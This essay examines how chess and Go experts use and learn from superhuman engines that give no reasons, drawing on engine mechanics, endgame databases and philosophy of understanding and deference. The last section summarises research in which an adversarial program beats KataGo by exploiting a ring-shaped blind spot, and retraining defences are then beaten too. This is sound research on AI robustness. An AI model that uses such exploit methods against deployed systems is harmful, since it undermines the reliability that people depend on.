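# How experts use and learn from superhuman AI advice that gives no reasons

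## Advisers that are stronger than experts and give no reasons

Experts in several fields now take advice from computer programs that are better than they are at the task and give no reasons for their recommendations. This has gone on longest in board games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs have pulled further ahead of people since. Go, the East Asian game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones, followed in 2016. Comparable programs have since reached science, mathematics and medicine, but games still supply most of the evidence, because players record every move and a stronger program can grade each one later. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) treats professional chess as a model case of how superhuman AI affects a society.

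An engine is a program that recommends moves, and four engines matter most here. AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned Go first from human games and then from games against itself. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games. It started from the rules and random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. KataGo is a free Go engine on the same general plan. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports training it in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers maintain, and its team describes it as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

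### What an engine returns

Given a position, an engine returns a move, an evaluation and a main line. The evaluation measures how good the position is. AlphaZero's runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and KataGo's gives a winning chance and a lead in points. Stockfish's is in pawns, and +1.0 used to mean an advantage worth one extra pawn. The Stockfish developers now scale the number so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent and 0.0 means an almost certain draw.

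The main line is the sequence of best moves the engine predicts for both sides after its recommended move. The engine outputs nothing more, and websites add labels such as "blunder" and "brilliant" to its numbers.

### How it gets there

AlphaZero is the engine whose inner workings are easiest to follow. Its core is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numbers are adjusted during training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move and a single value that forecasts the result. The probabilities are a first guess about which moves to examine.

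Search, the engine's exploration of possible continuations, then tests the guess. It consists of many trial lines. Each one starts from the current position and follows a move, a reply, a reply to that, until it reaches a position that the search has not visited before. The network scores the new position, and the score goes into the running average of every move on the way there. At each step the search follows the move with the highest total of

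V + 1.1 × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

in the version that Wu gives for KataGo. V is the move's average score so far and P is the network's first guess.

For example, suppose the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a first guess of 0.60, an average score of 0.52 and 80 visits, so the formula gives it a total of about 0.60. Move B has a first guess of 0.05 but an average score of 0.55 after 4 visits, so its total is 0.66. The next trial line goes through B because its total is higher. If B keeps scoring well, it gets more visits and overtakes A. Otherwise, the search drops it. At the end, the engine normally recommends the move with the most visits.

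The network gets good by playing against itself. It begins with random numbers, so the first games are nonsense. The search picks the moves for both sides, and when a game ends the rules supply a result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the value the network forecast, π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and p is the network's own first guess for that move. The first term shrinks as the forecasts get closer to the results, and the second shrinks as the first guesses get closer to the search's choices. A further term keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better choices to copy. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 engine championship.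 In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games and lost none.

This procedure does not require anything like a reason at any point. The first guesses copy the visit counts, the visit counts follow from average scores, and the scores are forecasts of who will win. Training does not reward statements such as "the knight has no good square", and the engine has no output that could express one. The network may well contain something that corresponds to a badly placed knight, but the user receives only the move and the numbers.

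Older engines came a little closer to giving reasons. The 2016 Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had written by hand, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. A user could in principle look up how much of a score came from king safety. But Stockfish chose its move by searching some 70 million positions a second, and the features described only the positions at the end of each line it searched. In Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game was so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn their own. Stockfish now uses a neural network too, which its team trained for the latest release on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from another engine, Leela.

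### How strong is superhuman?

Superhuman means reliably better than the best human at the task in question, not at everything. Chess has a standard measure for this, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out the same formula for official American ratings. In December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led the world list with 2804 points, 12 ahead of the nearest rivals. A lead of 12 points gives E = 0.517, hardly more than an even contest. Now set Carlsen against an imaginary player with a rating of 3604. D is 800, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. In a hundred games Carlsen could expect a single point, for instance from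 two draws and ninety-eight losses.

Nobody knows where a real engine would stand on that scale. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, a human would have to play Stockfish long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins before it could be placed there. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4103, but that figure comes from games between engines in a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, so subtracting Carlsen's 2804 from it would be meaningless. The Elo formula also becomes less accurate when the rating gap is wide. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked it against about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 engine games. The weaker player did slightly better than predicted in human games and slightly worse in engine games. Engines are still clearly stronger than humans, but nobody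 can say exactly by how much.

Superhuman advisers can also make mistakes. Stockfish discards more than 90% of possible moves to search the rest more deeply, so it sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that an exhaustive search would find. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a more serious failure in Go. An opponent built specifically to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine, beat it.

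### Move 37

The best-known example of unexplained machine play is from March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

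Google used a network's estimate to put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. Google's *AlphaGo* reports that the developers had trained the program on 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict the expert's choice 57% of the time. So the figure measures how unlike human play the move was, not whether or why it was good. Two games later, Lee won with a move 78 that had the same estimated chance.

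AlphaGo gave a move and a chance of winning, but people had to work out the reasons for the move. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, the European champion who advised AlphaGo's developers after losing to it 5–0, as saying that move 37 "goes against all conventional teaching". Fan did not know what to make of it at first either, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked together with the 18 black stones already on the board.

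### What counts as non-explanatory advice

Non-explanatory advice is a recommendation that comes with a score or a line of moves but no reason in terms a human uses. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of unsatisfactory advice.

Advice without reasons can still be correct. An endgame database is a complete table of the correct result and best moves for every chess position with few pieces. The table has no errors, though it doesn't include the reasons for any move. A human coach, in contrast, can give good-sounding reasons for a move that loses.

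Stockfish and KataGo give no reasons for their moves, although anyone can download them and inspect every number in their networks. A user who asks for more gets a longer search and more numbers. This differs from a grandmaster telling a pupil where to put the rook without explaining why, because the grandmaster has a reason and could state it if asked.

Advice with a misleading explanation is in one respect worse than advice with none, because the listener doesn't know that the real reason is missing. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, distinguish explanations that reflect what a model computes from "some alternative rationalisation". Such a rationalisation could arise with KataGo, whose network predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, in addition to giving a move and a winning chance. According to *Adversarial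 Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, outputs like this ownership forecast speed up training and play no part in choosing moves. A player could easily mistake the forecast for the reason behind a move ("Black gets the left side"), even if the forecast is accurate. Go engines "don't communicate off the board", as a commenter on *how go players disempower themselves to ai* puts it, and an engine that gives only a move and a score at least gives no false explanation.

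The main line complicates the definition of an adviser that gives no reasons. It shows the moves the engine predicts, and seeing what will happen is often enough to understand why a move is good. If the line is a queen sacrifice, a forced capture, a rook move to the back rank and checkmate, a club player won't need any further explanation of the sacrifice.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) shows a position in which most players would capture with a rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1. Part of its calculation continues with king to g7, rook to e1, queen to e5, rook to c2, and ends after eight White moves in a position where White is better. Next to the line, the researchers wrote that the idea is to regroup the pieces towards the queenside. Their note partly explains the move, while the line itself contains only moves.

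The two cases differ in their last position. Any player can see that checkmate is good, but "White is better" is another evaluation, and the player still has to work out why it is true of the position eight moves later. A single line also shows only one reply per turn, so a player who wonders about a different reply has to go back to the engine. These problems remain even when the engine is certain of the result. When Stockfish shows a score of 199.50, it has found a forced route of 25 moves into an endgame that the database lists as won, but a player could follow all 25 moves without learning any ideas from them.

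A main line can therefore help the reader work out an explanation, and occasionally it nearly is one. It still counts as non-explanatory advice because the reader has to supply the reason, and how hard that is depends on the reader. A grandmaster may immediately see a plan in a line that looks random to a beginner.

### What machines know and what people know

Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what a machine knows, where "know" loosely covers anything a network can represent. The overlap is large in chess. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet during training it found all twelve of the openings that people play most. Some knowledge lies only in H. The part of M outside H is what interests anyone who hopes to learn from an engine, and Schut and colleagues give move 37 as an example.

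An engine's strength does not prove that it has much to teach people. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. Only the last two give people something to learn. On the best hardware, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second. If its strength came only from that speed, the only lesson would be to check more positions, and no person could check nearly that many. Schut and colleagues also taught four grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero, which is some evidence that its strength does not come from computing power alone.

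A move's rarity doesn't show whether it lies outside human knowledge (H). Lee's move 78 was as improbable as move 37, and a human played it. Move 37 itself is now hard to classify as inside or outside H. Every Go student can replay it, so in one sense people have known it since 2016, but a student can memorize the move without knowing when to play another like it.

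## The difference between having the answer and understanding it

Many philosophers would say that a Go student who has memorized AlphaGo's move 37 but can't tell when a similar move would be a blunder has knowledge without understanding. To understand an answer is to grasp why it is right, and people show this by getting new and altered cases right without help. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding differs from knowledge and what someone who knows an answer needs in order to understand it.

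### The argument in three premises

The argument that an engine's answer can give knowledge but not understanding is short:

1. A person can come to know something by accepting it from a reliable source.
2. To understand why it is true, the person must grasp how it depends on the reasons for it, and be able to use that grasp in other cases.
3. An answer without reasons supplies neither the reasons nor the ability to use them.

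So a person who accepts such an answer can know that it is right and still not understand why.

Almost everyone agrees that people can learn things from reliable sources. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a traveller who hears that the next train arrives at 4:15 knows when it arrives, without needing to understand how timetables work. A driver learns from the fuel gauge that the tank is half empty. Similarly, a chess player who knows how strong Stockfish is can learn from it that a rook move is best, provided that Stockfish is reliable in that kind of position.

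The premise about understanding is more controversial. The philosopher Alison Hills defends it with the idea of "cognitive control". Someone can believe on a friend's word that people should donate to charity because they have a duty to help those in great need, yet have only a vague sense of how the duty supports the conclusion. According to Hills, a person who understands the claim can use that connection to draw further conclusions. They could say, for instance, whether the same reason applies to a gift to an opera house.

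Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, draws a similar requirement from how scientists work. He and Dennis Dieks propose that people can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations". Someone who thinks of a gas as a swarm of fast molecules can say that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside, without working out by how much. Similarly, a chess player who understands why a bishop is badly placed can say roughly how a pawn exchange would affect it, while a player who has only the engine's evaluation has to run the engine again.

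De Regt also distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding, and argues that neither guarantees the other. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. Players who click through an engine's main line and nod at each move could be making the same mistake, so their saying that they understand is weak evidence that they do.

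The remaining premise, about answers without reasons, looks true almost by definition. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, even a stated reason isn't enough for understanding. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a father tells his young son so. The boy knows the cause, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down, because he has no conception of how wiring could start a fire. Since a true reason can fail to produce understanding, a move and a number given without a reason will fail more often.

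### Can one person give understanding to another?

Linda Zagzebski concludes from cases like this that understanding "cannot be given to another person at all" (quoted in Boyd 2017, *Testifying Understanding*). On her view, people have to do the grasping for themselves, and the most a good teacher can do is set up a situation in which the student may come to understand as well.

Boyd thinks this is too strong. Some understanding is easy, and people can get it by listening. If a colleague turns up late and says "traffic", everyone in the room understands why. Other understanding is easy only for people with the right background knowledge, so an expert may get it from a sentence that would mean nothing to a beginner. In Boyd's view, philosophers deny that testimony can give understanding because they concentrate on things that are hard to understand.

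This objection limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. "Traffic" works because it is a reason, whereas an engine's move comes without one. An expert may still work out the reason for the move, as Fan Hui did with move 37, but has to use their own knowledge to do it.

Some philosophers object to the contrast between knowledge and understanding. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, contrary to most epistemologists who have written about it. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa add that the abilities involved are not special to understanding, because ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. If they are right, we should say that the player knows the move is best but doesn't know why. Either way, anyone trying to learn from an engine faces the same problem.

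### Is the black box to blame?

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that using a model to understand something in the world is different from understanding how the model works, and that opacity is mostly irrelevant to the first. If so, the fact that nobody can follow what the millions of numbers in an engine's network are doing does little to explain why people can have its answer without understanding it.

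Sullivan's simplest case is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. This rule represents a mild preference for similar neighbours, and the board ends up segregated. The model showed that such preferences alone could produce segregation, and understanding this doesn't require knowing which coin moved when or which programming language a later version used. But the model did not show why real cities are segregated until researchers found some evidence that such preferences influence where people live. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

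She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognizes melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network's results can add to their understanding. Another, Deep Patient, predicts illnesses from medical records, but it seems partly to track doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it suggests hypotheses more than it explains disease. The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it was 91% accurate for men and 83% for women, but many of the features it used were things like grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. It therefore explains nothing about where sexual orientation comes from. Because the three networks provide different amounts of understanding despite their similar opacity, Sullivan concludes that the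 difference comes from their links to the world. Many others have echoed this view, according to *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025).

Endgame databases are an awkward case for Sullivan's account. They have no link uncertainty, because their entries are the actual results of chess positions under perfect play. They aren't opaque either, since anyone can read an entry and the method of making the table can be described in a few sentences. Yet a player can consult one for hours and not understand why a move wins. Sullivan allows that some models may answer no explanatory questions and serve only to predict, and that explaining mathematical relations may need something other than empirical evidence. She gives good grounds for thinking that a black box need not prevent understanding, but a player can still have a trustworthy answer without knowing why it is right.

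### Masters who cannot say why

The most serious objection to the argument is that human experts often can't give reasons either. A grandmaster in a speed game picks strong moves in a second or two and often can't say what was wrong with the moves they rejected. If understanding requires reasons, grandmasters seem not to understand much of their own chess, and it is unfair to complain that engines leave reasons out.

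Philosophers often illustrate this difference with the chicken-sexer, who correctly sorts day-old chicks into male and female without being able to say how. Zagzebski is willing to grant such a person knowledge but not understanding. She ties understanding to the ability to give reasons, and it does sound odd to say that someone understands the American Civil War if they can't explain anything about it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Grimm, in later work, holds that a person can understand something without being able to put it into words.

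The better reply is to judge understanding by what a person can do, without requiring them to explain it. If one pawn in the grandmaster's position is moved, the grandmaster will choose a different move when the change calls for it. A player who copied the original move from an engine can't tell whether it still works. By this test, the grandmaster understands a good deal without being able to state it, and the player who copied the move doesn't understand it.

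This reply raises two problems. Silent understanding is hard to pass on, so a master who has it may be a poor teacher. And by the same standard the engine might understand chess too, since it handles new and altered positions better than anyone. De Regt would not rule that out. In his account understanding does not depend on subjective awareness, and he and his colleagues have begun work on a common benchmark for humans and machines, according to the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt*. By his criterion, understanding does not require exact calculation. An engine relies heavily on such calculation, though a network's first guess before any search is closer to what he has in mind. Even if the engine does understand chess, people don't gain that understanding unless someone finds a way to extract it.

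### Tests that tell them apart

If understanding is an ability, someone can test for it. The tests all require that the engine be switched off:

- New cases. The person plays positions of the same kind that they have never seen.
- Altered cases. The examiner changes one detail of a familiar position, such as the square of a pawn, and the person has to notice whether the old answer still holds.
- Predicting when the answer flips. The person says in advance which changes would make the recommended move wrong.
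- Teaching someone else. Another player improves after hearing the person's explanation.

Testing people on new cases exposes those who have only memorized answers, but not chicken-sexers, who sort unfamiliar chicks all day. Altered cases are harder to pass by familiarity, because the position looks like one with a known answer. Predicting when a change will flip the answer comes closest to what Hills and Grimm describe, a grasp of how changing one thing changes another. Teaching is the only one of the four tests that requires experts to convey their understanding, so those who can't explain what they know may fail it even though they understand and pass the other three. Someone who can't cope with a moved pawn, however, probably doesn't understand the position.

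In 1988 the British computer scientist Donald Michie applied the teaching test to machines by setting out three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in symbols, for instance as a list of rules. The ultra-strong criterion also requires the program to teach those rules to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied the same data without the program's help.

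AlphaZero easily meets the weak criterion, using games against itself as the data, but it doesn't meet the strong one at all. Meeting the strong criterion wouldn't by itself help a player much, because a list of ten thousand correct rules would satisfy it without teaching anyone. Michie's comparison group is important because people who study examples usually improve anyway. A pupil's progress shows that the rules helped only if it exceeds that of people who had just the examples. Researchers have since run experiments with this design.

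In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle experiment and every chemical reaction. They write that scientists would gladly use it but would not be satisfied. They adopt de Regt's criterion because it judges understanding by what scientists can do afterwards. If a program found the best battery material ever, that would count as understanding only if chemists could use the underlying principle elsewhere without computing everything again. By this standard, they class AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as an oracle.

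Krenn and colleagues also collected accounts from dozens of scientists of how computers had helped them to new ideas. In one case, a computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure unexpectedly gave alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of a dense pack of NH₃ molecules. The researchers recognized this as spontaneous ionization, a familiar process in acid–base chemistry, and it became a general principle for matter under high pressure that chemists can apply without a simulation. As of 2022, Krenn and colleagues had found no case in which a machine reached new scientific understanding by itself.

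Krenn et al. (2022) would credit a machine with understanding if it met either of two conditions. It could recognize the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context, or it could transfer its understanding to a human expert. To test the transfer, a human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. The teacher passes if the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations. Michie's criterion is easier to score because it counts the pupil's correct answers and doesn't require judging whether the machine understands anything.

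### Queen against rook

Endgame databases make a good test case because their advice is never wrong. If a player fails to learn from one, bad advice can't be the cause.

*How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) recounts Ken Thompson's explanation of a program he wrote at Bell Laboratories for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The program listed all 1.9 million legal positions and gave a 0 to every position in which a player was already checkmated. Then it worked backwards. A position got a 1 if some move led from it to a 0. It got a 2 if every legal move led to a position the program had already marked, because then the player to move could not escape. After half a day on a mainframe, more than 1.7 million positions had a number. The highest was 61 half-moves, so no win takes longer than 31 moves. The program used no idea a player would recognize, such as driving the king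 to the edge.

Masters regarded this ending as easy, but when Thompson and Friedel invited strong players at a New Jersey tournament to win it against the computer's defence, they repeatedly failed. According to the columnist Rubery, in *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, the ending usually looks easy in tournaments because the defender doesn't know how to make it difficult.

The best-known victim was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times United States champion. Friedel remembers the episode happening in the early 1980s, but Rubery dates it to 1978. Browne's starting position was one of only two that need the full 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare. He gave up after 45 moves, conceding that he would not finish in time.

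Browne prepared better for a rematch and captured the rook on move 50, the last one allowed. *Browne v Belle*, in which the Chess.com member DavidMMIX annotated both games, singles out the final 16 moves. In them Browne repeatedly created zugzwang, where a player would be fine if they could pass, but any move makes their position worse. Zugzwang is a named technique that other players can study and use from other positions. Browne had learned enough to win against perfect defence without help, though he had not learned to play like the database and still took at least 19 moves more than necessary.

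Friedel later tried the same ending on others. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, both world champions, failed in a hurried attempt in a press room and laughed at the computer's defence. Peter Leko, then a 14-year-old guest at Friedel's house, was sure he could win but also failed. He then worked out the method in his head, lying in bed in the dark. At breakfast he announced that he had found it, and he went on to beat the computer with flawless play.

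Leko passed the test of new cases, though no machine had explained anything to him. The database's replies had only shown him that his first idea was wrong. His success also shows why transfer to a human must be defined carefully before it counts as evidence that a machine understands. Leko understood the ending better after playing the computer, but nobody would conclude that the database, a table of 1.9 million numbers, understood it. Krenn and colleagues avoid this result only because their test requires the teacher to explain the theory and has the referee question the teacher as well as the student.

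### Two bishops against knight

People thought they knew how to win with queen against rook. In another ending, two bishops against a knight, the database changed the accepted result. Experts had believed that the defender could reach safety with a corner set-up named after the nineteenth-century analysts Kling and Horwitz. In 1972 John Roycroft, an English endgame specialist, showed that the bishops could force the defender out of a corner set-up of this sort. But the defender seemed able to build a similar one in another corner, so Roycroft had to leave the question open.

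In 1983 the endgame magazine EG reported that Thompson's Belle had shown the Kling and Horwitz position to be a win for the bishops. The ending of two bishops against a knight is also a win in general, apart from some exceptional short draws, but it can take 66 moves without a capture. The magazine pointed out that the 50-move rule would therefore need another amendment. Players learned a new fact about chess that they could rely on completely.

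*Expert against Oracle* (1988) describes Roycroft's attempt to learn to win the ending with the help of the database. He knew more about endgames than almost anyone and could look up the best move in any position, but he did not learn to beat the database reliably. Queen against rook had taken one good idea and some practice to learn. In this ending, the winning side has to play accurately for twice as long, and much of the time a human player cannot see from the board whether the position is getting closer to a win.

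### Rules from the tables

John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician, used the databases more systematically. In the 1990s he published three books drawn from them, on rook endings, pawnless endings and minor-piece endings (those with bishops and knights). A table doesn't mark which positions are instructive, so much of his work was choosing which ones to look at. Positions of mutual zugzwang, in which each player would get a better result if the opponent had to move, are especially useful because they show a reader what the result depends on.

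Nunn also named patterns he found. Rubery prints a queen-against-rook position that the database lists as mate in 19 and reports Nunn's term for Black's arrangement, the "third-rank defence", in which the rook holds back the enemy king along the third rank from the edge. A player can learn to recognize this pattern and prepare a plan against it, while knowing that the mate takes 19 moves doesn't help with the next position.

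The databases list only results, so to write these books Nunn had to add a judgement about what people find difficult. In a list of results, a draw that any beginner could hold looks the same as one that most grandmasters would lose. Thompson noticed that his program didn't keep trying in a drawn position, and would give up its queen for the rook because the result stayed the same. Even with Nunn's judgement added, his rules cover families of positions and have exceptions, and at the exceptions the reader is back to memorizing moves.

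This kind of work mostly stops when there are more pieces on the board. Computers have since solved all endings with up to seven pieces, which Friedel puts at some five hundred trillion positions. He calls the resulting play "completely incomprehensible". One seven-piece position takes 549 moves to win against the best defence. People can replay all 549 and confirm that the last is checkmate, but for long stretches strong players see no plan in them.

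### Are there truths with no short explanation?

Perhaps nobody can explain the 549-move win because no explanation is shorter than the moves themselves. Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics, makes this idea exact by measuring the complexity of a sequence of digits as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros are simple, since a one-line program prints them. A sequence is incompressible if no program shorter than the sequence prints it. Gregory Chaitin, one of the theory's founders, holds that comprehension is a kind of compression, because to understand facts is to find simpler rules that produce them.

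Incompressible sequences certainly exist, and counting is enough to prove it. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n binary digits. Programs that are shorter by at least k digits have at most n − k digits, and there are only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

of those. Each program prints at most one sequence, so the share of sequences that anyone can shorten by k digits or more is below 2¹⁻ᵏ. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in 500,000. Almost every long sequence has no description much shorter than itself, and if Chaitin is right about comprehension, there is almost nothing in it to understand.

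By contrast, a short program containing the rules of chess and Thompson's backward marking can print an entire endgame database. By this measure, the 549-move win also has a short explanation, consisting of the rules and a method for checking that the win follows from them. Players can't use that explanation during a game, because the check takes half a day on a mainframe. They need one that is both short and quick to apply at the board, and the theory doesn't guarantee that one exists, even where there is a short program.

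People can sometimes find a rule they can understand by settling for less than perfect play. Browne's zugzwang technique finds a win, though not the fastest one. A rule that picks the perfect move in all 1.9 million positions might be too long to learn, but a teenager can remember one that merely wins. Nobody has found even this rougher kind of rule for the longest endings. Each move in them may be right only because every alternative fails for a different reason, in which case a full explanation would be a list of all the failures. Some machine-checked proofs in mathematics raise the same worry.

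Nobody has shown that the long wins are incompressible, and doing so would be hard. Chaitin proved that any fixed set of consistent axioms can establish incompressibility for only finitely many sequences, even though infinitely many are incompressible. Outside mathematics, the evidence is usually just that strong players have looked for an idea and not found one. Such evidence can mislead. Browne had no winning method for queen against rook after his first game against Belle, but he had one by the rematch.

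## When an expert should follow advice that cannot be checked

Experts often have to decide whether to follow advice before they have had time to understand it. A chess player preparing for tomorrow's opponent may see Stockfish recommend a move that looks wrong. If the player follows the main line to its end and still finds no reason for the move, they can use it anyway or trust their own judgement.

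There is a simple argument for always following a chess engine's advice. The engine is right more often than the player. When the two disagree, the player can't tell when the engine is wrong, because that would take understanding the player lacks. So a player who overrides the engine will reject good moves more often than bad ones. The same argument would also apply to a doctor using a diagnostic program that was reliably better than doctors.

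### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose the adviser is right in 95 of 100 decisions and the expert in 80, and they never make a mistake on the same decision. They agree on 75 decisions and are right on all of them. They disagree on the other 25, where the adviser is right 20 times and the expert 5 times. The expert would get 95 decisions right by always deferring, 87.5 on average by tossing a coin over each disagreement, and 80 by ignoring the adviser.

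Overriding the advice helps only if the expert can pick out a group of disagreements in which they are right more than half the time. Suppose the expert overrides whenever the advice feels badly wrong. If they have that feeling about 3 of the adviser's 5 mistakes and 2 of its 20 correct recommendations, the total rises to 96. If they have it about 3 of the mistakes and 6 of the correct recommendations, the total falls to 92. Correct recommendations outnumber mistakes four to one among the disagreements, so overriding helps only if the feeling is more than four times as likely when the adviser is wrong as when it is right.

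The example favors the expert, because difficult decisions tend to be difficult for everyone. If the expert is also wrong on 3 of the adviser's 5 mistakes, the expert can correct only 2, against 17 decisions where the adviser is right and the expert is wrong. The feeling would then have to be more than eight times as likely when the adviser is wrong as when it is right.

Counting right and wrong answers also leaves out how much each mistake matters. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse describes KataGo's remaining errors as mostly tiny, often a fraction of a point. Morse thinks a perfect player would gain less than 14 points on KataGo over a whole game. An expert gains very little by catching one of these errors but can lose the game by wrongly overriding the engine in a fight.

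But the very best experts can recognize some of the engine's mistakes. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, has sometimes called a KataGo recommendation an error in commentaries on his own championship games, according to Morse. Whether Shin gains by overriding the engine depends on how often he is right in such cases, and a few examples aren't enough to establish that.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

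Philosophers have long argued about the same question for human authorities. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that an authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons for acting rather than be weighed alongside them. He calls this pre-emption, and his defence of it resembles the arithmetic above. If people only give some extra weight to a better judge, they will still follow their own opinion in some disagreements, and over many cases they will do worse than the judge. Linda Zagzebski extends the idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that replaces the listener's other reasons for or against it.

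Critics such as the philosopher Jennifer Lackey reply that people who have set their own reasons aside have no way to notice when an authority is badly wrong. These critics would instead treat the authority's word as strong evidence and weigh it with all the other evidence.

In the example of 100 decisions, on both views the expert should follow the adviser unless there is some sign of a mistake, but the views differ on how confident the expert should be. If the adviser's word replaces the expert's own reasons, the expert should be 95% confident in every case. If the expert weighs the two opinions, that confidence should fall to 80% when they disagree, because the adviser is right in all 75 cases of agreement but in only 20 of the 25 disagreements. Weighing seems the better way to decide what to believe, even for an expert who always follows the adviser. It also gives experts a reason to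 form their own opinion before seeing the adviser's, since a disagreement shows where a second check is most worthwhile.

Raz leaves room for exceptions by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. For example, if exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction, anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong without redoing the sum, even though it may be off by less than one. A total that is off by several thousand may look fine. An expert can therefore defer to an adviser in general and still reject an answer with a visible flaw.

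Some philosophers doubt that a program can be an authority, because it has no beliefs to share and doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that a program could be an authority even so. The case for deference requires only reliability, so it doesn't depend on whether the program counts as an authority. A stronger objection is that an adviser's average reliability may be a poor guide to its reliability on the decision at hand.

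### Where a strong adviser is weak

An adviser that is right 95% of the time may be wrong nearly every time in one kind of position. The standard example in chess is the fortress, a set-up that the weaker side can hold indefinitely despite being far behind in material. In 2017 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose publicized a composed position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, and White has only a king and four pawns. White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another, because pawns shut in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. Engines scored the position as winning for Black.

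Engines evaluate such positions incorrectly because they follow each line for only a limited number of moves. Black still has an enormous material advantage at the end of every line, so the score stays high, even though a person can see that no line leads to a win for Black.

This is a clear mistake in Raz's sense. If the evaluation shows a winning advantage for Black but stays the same for thirty moves while nothing changes on the board, the player has a specific reason to doubt it. Newer engines handle many fortresses better, but a good player who sees a large advantage in a completely blocked position should still check whether progress is possible before trusting the evaluation.

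Go engines have had a weakness that is harder to see. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers built a program to attack KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacking program. Its most effective method was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used the same method to beat KataGo-based programs without a computer's help.

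KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

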